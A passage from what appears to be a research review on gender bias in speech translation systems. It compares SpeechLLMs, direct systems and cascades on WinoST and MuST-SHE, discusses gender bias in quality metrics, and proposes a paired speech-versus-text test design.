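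The size of the effect is unknown. The 2020 system resembles the encoder–decoder that preserved information about the speaker's gender so well. It had no adapter, its encoder was first trained on speech recognition, and all its translated speech came from MuST-C. But Conti and colleagues found that the voice often influences gender through words such as "I", and WinoST's sentences are about two people other than the speaker. That should weaken the effect but may not remove it, because the most influential word was a different one in about half of Conti and colleagues' reversed examples.

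Microsoft's experiment is also somewhat reassuring. After the system learned to follow the speaker's voice, its accuracy on words with a content cue rose slightly, even though many such sentences in MuST-SHE are about someone other than the speaker. However, this accuracy is averaged over voices that match the gender of the person mentioned and voices that don't, so gains on the first group could hide losses on the second.

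Researchers could check this without new recordings by splitting MuST-SHE's segments with a content cue according to whether the speaker and the person mentioned have the same gender. If a system relies on the speaker's voice even when the content indicates the gender, it will get more feminine words wrong when a man is speaking about a woman than when a woman is speaking about a woman. The two groups would be small, with only about 250 Italian segments each, and they contain different sentences.

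A better test would have several women and several men read the same WinoMT sentences, with a *he* and a *she* version of each. If the voice acts as a gender cue, women's recordings will produce more feminine nouns than men's in both versions. If some voices are merely harder to recognise, the system will lose nouns or miss pronouns, without this consistent shift towards the reader's gender. Several readers of each gender are needed because any two people also differ in accent, speed and clarity. Running the same recordings through a cascade would help distinguish these explanations, since its translation step receives only the transcript.

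Synthetic voices would make this affordable. Liu and colleagues used two programs that classify voices by gender to check beforehand that their synthetic voices didn't sound more feminine when reading feminine passages. They had one male and one female voice per language, which would be too few here. The licence for the original WinoST recordings forbids voice conversion, so they can't be converted into a man's voice. The findings on formants suggest that only lowering the pitch would imitate a male speaker poorly.

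### Asking speakers instead of inferring gender

MuST-SHE counts a translation as correct when it matches the gender forms the speaker uses, so a system that infers gender from the voice scores higher if it usually infers correctly. The score doesn't measure whether the system should make that inference. Conti and colleagues object that doing so risks treating gender as a biological property that anyone can read from a voice. The practice also harms people whose voices don't fit the expected pattern, including some transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. For a transgender woman, a system that follows the voice may be worse than one that ignores it, because it would consistently use masculine forms based on how she sounds.

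Gaido and colleagues noted that MuST-C contains almost no speakers whose voices differ from what is usually expected for their gender. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about errors for these speakers, and the published accuracies may be much too optimistic for them. The benchmarks also treat gender as binary, so they don't measure how a system serves somebody who wants neither masculine nor feminine forms.

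Ignoring the voice also has a drawback, because some of the systems that did so put more than nine-tenths of women's words about themselves in the masculine. Fucci and colleagues point out that their results contradict a common view in language technology, that removing information about gender makes a system fairer, but they do not recommend that systems assign gender by voice.

The usual reply is to let speakers state which forms they want. Gaido and colleagues did this in 2020 with separate models for women and men. The Microsoft researchers trained a single model with masculine, feminine and automatic settings, the last of which chooses forms based on the speaker's voice. To teach the model to follow the setting, they included men's recordings with feminine translations and women's with masculine ones. Over speakers of both genders, the feminine setting produced the requested form for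 89% of the words in Spanish and 88% in Italian, and the masculine setting for 90% and 88%. But adding the settings reduced accuracy for women in automatic mode to 81% in both languages, 4 to 6 points lower than in the version without them.

A stated preference covers only the speaker, not other people they mention, such as a doctor, and a recording with several speakers needs a preference for each of them. Someone also has to ask for it, which is easy in a translation app but often impossible with archived recordings. When nobody can ask, a system could avoid gendered wording where the language allows it, though Conti and colleagues note that current models rarely do so on their own.

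Stating the speaker's gender also removes much of the difference between speech and text on these sentences. A text system or a cascade can receive the gender as a tag, as the tagged cascade of 2020 did, so it doesn't need the voice for that information.

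## Speech-capable language models against cascades

The speech systems of 2020 usually translated less well than the text systems they were compared with, and shared few components with them. Hearing to Translate (Papi et al., 2025) largely removes both problems. It tests 22 systems on the same recordings. The best SpeechLLMs it tests translate as well as the best cascades, and the cascades cover every pairing of a few recognisers and language models, so the gender gap can be traced to a particular component.

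### Gender gaps beside translation quality

The suite covers six SpeechLLMs, four direct systems and twelve cascades. The direct systems are Whisper, SeamlessM4T v2, Canary and OWSM. They can also transcribe speech, so Papi and colleagues built the cascades by passing transcripts from each one to three language models, Aya Expanse, Gemma 3 and Tower+, for translation. Aya and Gemma are general-purpose, while Tower+ specialises in translation. The researchers tested only models of about 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

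In the table below, quality is the xCOMET score, out of 100, for translations of FLEURS recordings from English into seven languages. xCOMET is a model trained to predict human ratings, and FLEURS is a collection of sentences read aloud. The WinoST gap is the relative gap in F1 between men and women, averaged over German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The speaker gap compares quality for men's and women's FLEURS recordings, and a negative number means the system translated the women's recordings better. The figures for cascades are averages over the four recognisers.

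| | Quality | WinoST gap | Speaker gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SpeechLLMs** | | | |
| Voxtral | 94.7 | 8.6% | −1.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.4 | 12.2% | −0.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.2 | 48.1% | −1.6% |
| Spire | 81.4 | 14.5% | −0.8% |
| DeSTA2 | 78.3 | 14.0% | −0.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 71.0 | 65.8% | −2.3% |
| **Direct systems** | | | |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 88.6 | 30.9% | −1.3% |
| OWSM | 51.7 | 51.6% | 8.5% |
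| Canary | – | 8.6% | – |
| **Cascades** | | | |
| with Tower+ | 93.0 | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| with Aya | 93.0 | 18.4% | −1.6% |
| with Gemma 3 | 92.7 | 25.9% | −1.2% |

Whisper is missing because it translates only into English. Canary doesn't cover Chinese, so it has no comparable averages for FLEURS.

Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni scored higher than every cascade on these sentences, and their WinoST gaps were smaller than those of 8 of the 12 cascades. A model that takes in speech directly can therefore translate well and have a fairly small gender gap.

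The WinoST gap averages 27% for SpeechLLMs, 30% for the three direct systems and 13% for cascades. Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio account for most of the difference between SpeechLLMs and cascades, and without those two the SpeechLLMs average 12%.

Phi-4-Multimodal's F1 gap of 65.8% means that for every 100 men whose gender it got right, it got at most about 34 women right. For Voxtral, the figure is at most about 91 women. These are upper limits because F1 understates the difference in correct translations when a system favours masculine forms.

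Systems with higher translation quality tend to have smaller WinoST gaps, but mostly because the weak systems have large ones. Across the 20 systems with both scores, the correlation is −0.66, close to the −0.72 that Kocmi and colleagues found between BLEU and ΔG for text systems in 2020. Among the 14 systems with a quality score above 90, quality predicts little about the gap, with a correlation of only −0.17 and gaps ranging from −4% to 27%. DeSTA2 and Spire are exceptions among the weak systems, with gaps of only about 14%.

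These correlations are rough, since 12 of the 14 good translators share just three language models. The two scores also cover different languages. Dutch, for example, counts towards the quality score but not the WinoST gap, and Phi-4-Multimodal's developers don't list it among the model's speech languages.

Missing nouns could also affect the WinoST gaps. The main results table omits the two F1 scores behind each gap and the number of translations without a recognisable gender. In a small human evaluation, native speakers marked 10 omissions in Voxtral's output and 6 in the output of a Canary and Aya cascade. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but they are a reason to report coverage even for systems that translate well.

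The speaker gaps are much smaller than the WinoST gaps, but they measure whether a system translates women's recordings as well as men's, not whether it uses the right gender. In FLEURS, people read sentences aloud from an existing text translation test, so "I" in a recording doesn't refer to the person speaking. The one large speaker gap, OWSM's, is also doubtful, because OWSM scored 8.5% better on men's recordings with xCOMET but 7.1% better on women's with MetricX, another automatic quality metric.

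### Changing the recogniser and changing the language model

Papi and colleagues conclude that gender bias comes mainly from the part of a system that generates text. Their evidence is the WinoST gap of every cascade, shown in the next table. The first column shows the gap when the speech model translates by itself.

| Speech model | By itself | With Tower+ | With Aya | With Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
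| Whisper | – | −3.9% | 17.8% | 26.1% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 30.9% | −3.1% | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Canary | 8.6% | −4.0% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| OWSM | 51.6% | −4.2% | 18.9% | 25.2% |

The choice of language model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the gap among the 12 cascades. Changing the language model while keeping the same recogniser moves the gap by about 30 points, whereas changing only the recogniser moves it by at most 1.3 points.

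The conclusion is hard to dispute for cascades on these recordings. But the recogniser can have little effect on the result here, because the recordings are clean and contain only short sentences read by one American woman. The recogniser that Costa-jussà and colleagues tried in 2020 already got nearly all the pronouns right. Four good modern recognisers probably produce almost identical transcripts, so each cascade is close to a text system.

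The recognisers differ much more on difficult audio. On segments of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube videos, cascades with Aya scored about 66 for quality when Whisper or Canary supplied the transcript, but 53.7 with OWSM and only 36.6 with SeamlessM4T v2. Papi and colleagues also found that recognisers often invented text in background noise, and that the language models passed these errors on or made them worse. They didn't measure the gender gap on such recordings, and it could still be large if a recogniser misses "she" because of noise.

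The first column of the table can be used to compare a speech model translating directly with the same model passing its transcript to a language model. Which approach had the smaller gap depended on the pair of models. SeamlessM4T v2 and OWSM had larger gaps by themselves than in any cascade. Canary had a smaller gap by itself than with Aya or Gemma 3, but a slightly larger one than with Tower+, if the direction of the gap is ignored.

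For SpeechLLMs, the evidence that the language model matters most is weaker. DeSTA2, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral all use audio encoders from Whisper, but their gaps are 14%, 48% and 9%, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the gap. However, these models also differ in their adapters, training and the size of the Whisper encoder. DeSTA2 also gives its language model Whisper's transcript along with the audio features, which makes it partly a cascade.

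A better test would compare a SpeechLLM with a cascade built on the same language model. Papi and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3, but only for general quality. Qwen3-Omni scored 94.4 on FLEURS from English, and the Qwen3 cascades scored 91.3 to 93.1. Without WinoST results for those cascades, we cannot tell whether Qwen3-Omni's 12% gap is larger or smaller than the gap would be for the text-only Qwen3.

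The closest available comparison is between two models derived from TowerBase: TowerInstruct, which translates text, and Spire, which translates speech. Manna and colleagues' published accuracies for TowerInstruct in Italian imply a relative F1 gap of roughly 10%, assuming that unrecognisable nouns were equally common for men and women. Spire's gap across five languages is 14.5%. The difference is small and could easily be due to the languages tested or the two models' later training.

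Tower+ does well on WinoST because it uses pronouns well, and WinoST sentences nearly always contain one that shows the person's gender. But in the later study by Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Tower+ (listed as TowerPlus) chose masculine forms in 93% of Spanish translations when the source had no gender cue. A cascade with Tower+ should therefore do well on "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" but badly when a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". Papi and colleagues call its cascades the most equitable in the suite, which is true for sentences with a pronoun that shows gender.

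Canary may have the same split. Its WinoST gap is as small as Voxtral's, but the Microsoft study found that Canary, possibly an earlier version, got only about one in ten Spanish words right when women spoke about themselves.

One woman read all of WinoST's sentences. Her voice may also give SpeechLLMs and direct systems an advantage over cascades, whose language models receive only a transcript. The advantage may be small, because the adapters that Fucci and colleagues studied removed much of the information about a speaker's gender, but nobody can rule it out with recordings of only one reader.

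Papi and colleagues also compared the WinoST gap with the stereotype gap. They likewise divided the stereotype gap by the usually higher score, in this case accuracy on stereotypical sentences. The two gaps correlated at 0.54, so systems that did worse on women also tended to do worse on people in occupations unusual for their gender. The Tower+ cascades were near zero on both. By contrast, in the scores that Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019, SYSTRAN had large gender gaps but only modest stereotype gaps.

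### Earlier results for SeamlessM4T

Two years earlier, Meta's *SeamlessM4T* (2023) had compared a direct system with a cascade on English sentences without any gender cue, read aloud in a synthetic voice. For example, "I'm a homemaker" can become *Soy amo de casa* or *Soy ama de casa* in Spanish. The researchers scored each translation against a masculine and a feminine human translation with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of letters two texts share.

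SeamlessM4T's translations matched the masculine versions better in every language except Thai. The cascade, which combined Whisper with Meta's text translation model NLLB, matched them better in every language. Where the differences were largest, the two systems were almost the same:

| Masculine minus feminine chrF | SeamlessM4T | Whisper and NLLB |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Spanish | 10.0 | 10.3 |

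Direct translation therefore did not clearly change the masculine default. The size of the differences is harder to interpret. In Spanish and French, the masculine plural is also the ordinary form for a mixed group, so translating "friends" as masculine does not necessarily indicate bias. A system that translates badly also matches fewer letters in both versions, which makes the difference smaller.

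The researchers also tested translation into English, using masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence as the source. English usually doesn't mark the difference, so a robust system should translate both versions equally well. SeamlessM4T did better on the masculine version in 15 of 18 languages, and Whisper in 16 of 18. The largest difference was 6.4 points for SeamlessM4T, in Tamil, and 5.3 points for Whisper, in Spanish.

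According to *Seamless* (2023), the second version of the model was consistently more robust in this sense than the first, but its preference for masculine forms did not consistently decrease. One measure can improve without the other because they test different abilities. A system can translate both *ama de casa* and *amo de casa* as "homemaker" without having to choose between the two Spanish forms.

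Testers also red-teamed the second version, deliberately trying to provoke serious errors. Of their 438 attempts, 13 produced a serious gender error in the translated text. They tried many kinds of input, from tongue twisters to medical warnings, and only some attempts concerned gender, so this result doesn't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) had already tested text translation with the same kind of sentence. It introduced the written collection, with three sentence patterns and 118 descriptions of people in 50 languages, and found that text translation also scored higher on the masculine versions. It used different systems and a version of BLEU instead of chrF, so its scores can't be compared directly with the later ones. The direction of the gap differed for Arabic sentences translated into English. Text translation did better on the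 masculine versions, while SeamlessM4T did better on the feminine versions when given them as speech.

SeamlessM4T can also translate written text, so running the written sentences through the same model would have shown whether speech caused the difference in Arabic. Meta's bias test compared speech-to-text with speech-to-speech translation, so all its input was audio.

### Quality scores that prefer masculine forms

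Comparisons at equal quality depend on quality metrics, which are themselves gender-biased. Zaranis and colleagues (2025) found that metrics that don't use a human reference translation tend to score masculine translations higher when the source leaves gender open, and sometimes even when the source requires a feminine form.

*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the first problem in six languages by scoring a masculine and a feminine translation of each English sentence that had no gender cue. An unbiased system would rate both translations the same, for a ratio of 1. All five scoring systems tested rated the feminine version lower in all six languages. The table shows how much lower for three of the systems.

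| | Spanish | French | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi 23 XL | 6.0% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| MetricX-24 XL | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 2.6% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

The bias isn't limited to models trained on human ratings, since it also appears in GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a large language model to list the errors in a translation. All five systems also scored gender-neutral translations 1% to 6% lower than gendered ones in the three languages tested.

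When the source did specify gender, results varied by language. The five systems ranked the correct translation higher in 94% to 99% of German cases, but in only 55% to 79% of Hindi cases. A smaller version of MetricX-24 did so in only 34% of Arabic cases, usually ranking the wrong gender higher.

Papi and colleagues used larger models from the same two families, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 XXL. Jang and colleagues didn't test those versions, but a bias of similar size would hardly change the ranking by overall quality. Suppose one sentence in ten refers to a woman without indicating her gender, and one system always translates these sentences with feminine forms while another always uses masculine forms. If the feminine versions score 3% lower, the first system's average score is only about 0.3% lower.

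The bias matters more for speaker gaps, most of which are below 2%. On recordings of people talking about themselves, a system that correctly used feminine forms for women could score 2% or 3% lower on women's recordings and appear to serve women worse than a system that used masculine forms for them. FLEURS probably contains too few such sentences for this to matter much. The bias doesn't affect the WinoST gap, because the WinoMT software checks the noun's gender and doesn't rate the translation.

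Jang and colleagues propose a correction that swaps the gender in a translation and scores both versions. The more the scores differ without good reason, the more weight the method gives to a separate judgement by a language model told to ignore irrelevant gender differences. With an older version of COMETKiwi, the correction reduced the penalty on feminine translations from 2.1% to 0.8% in Italian and from 2.2% to 1.4% in French.

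A quality metric that receives only the transcript would miss many errors in speech translation, even if it were unbiased. It would rate *sono nato* and *sono nata* equally for "I was born", although one misgenders the speaker. Züfle and colleagues tested COMETKiwi, which uses the transcript, on 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE that differ only in gender. It scored the correct version higher in 62% of Spanish, 61% of French and 55% of Italian pairs. The researchers describe this as chance level. The figures are somewhat above 50%, perhaps because the topic sometimes suggests the speaker's gender, or because favouring masculine forms raises the figures if the pairs include more male speakers.

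BLASER, which compares the recording itself with the translation, did no better, at 52%. To test whether such models use the recording at all, the researchers replaced each recording with an unrelated one. For two scoring models that they had trained on speech, the correlation with human ratings fell by only 2 to 3 points, from about 18 and 20. These two models had evidently been scoring the translation almost entirely without using the source.

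A SpeechLLM used as a judge, by contrast, relied on what the speaker said, since its correlation with human ratings fell from 32 to 4 when the recordings were wrong. But it gave the masculine and feminine translations the same rating in most pairs. Neither kind of general quality score can replace a count of gender forms.

### Testing one model with speech and with text

A better-controlled comparison would give one model the same sentences as speech and as text. SeamlessM4T and Qwen3-Omni accept both, so the same language model would write both translations, removing the largest source of variation in the cascade results. Comparing Qwen3-Omni with Qwen3 would be less controlled because Qwen3-Omni's additional training may have changed how it translates text.

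A third condition would separate two effects of speech. The model could first transcribe each recording and then translate its own transcript as text. Three comparisons would follow:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Written sentence and the model's own transcript | Words lost or changed in recognition |
| The model's own transcript and the recording | Translating from audio instead of a transcript |
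| Women's and men's recordings of the same sentence | The influence of the voice |

Much of this comparison could use existing sentences. WinoMT sentences in *he* and *she* versions test whether the model uses the pronoun, and a *they* version tests whether it defaults to masculine forms. The comparison also needs first-person sentences whose translation depends on the speaker's gender, because a model can do well on one task and badly on the other, as Tower+ probably does. To be fair, it would include a version of each written first-person sentence that states the speaker's preferred gender.

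The recordings need several readers of each gender. With 20 readers, each would record about 365 of the 3,648 WinoMT sentences that contain *he* or *she*, so that every sentence has one female and one male reader. Synthetic voices would be cheaper, but they should not sound more feminine on some topics than on others. The voices that Liu and colleagues used nearly met this requirement. Topic had a detectable effect on only one measure in one language, and that effect was tiny compared with the difference between the male and female voices.

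Liu and colleagues also point out that a test must be able to detect the bias it looks for. Many speech models answer in one fixed voice, so checking whether that voice becomes more feminine will never reveal bias. WinoST has a single reader, so it similarly can't show whether the reader's gender affects the translation. Running the new test on two additional systems would show whether it works. The reader's gender should affect a cascade's output only through recognition errors, but it should strongly affect how the encoder–decoder that Fucci and colleagues studied translates first-person sentences.

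For each condition, researchers would report overall gender accuracy, along with coverage and conditional gender accuracy separately for men and women. They would also compare speech and text on the sentences where both produced a recognisable noun.

Using the same sentences in both conditions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the model gets 70% of the 1,822 women right from text and 68% from speech. If these were separate samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, so chance could explain the 2-point difference. In a paired comparison, only sentences with different results in the two conditions contribute to the difference. If the model got 91 women right only from text and 55 only from speech, the difference would still be 2 points, but the margin would shrink to about 1.3 points.

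This calculation treats every sentence as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. Many WinoMT sentences share an occupation, and one unclear reader can affect hundreds of recordings. To correct for this, researchers can recalculate the difference thousands of times with randomly drawn readers and occupations, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. They should do the same for the change in the gap between men and women, which has a wider margin of error than either group's accuracy.

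The first step would take little work, because Papi and colleagues have released their test suite and give language models nearly the same instructions for speech and for text. They have already run Qwen3-Omni on the WinoST recordings. Running it on the written WinoMT sentences would provide the missing text result for one model that translates well, although the speech result would still be based on recordings of only one reader.
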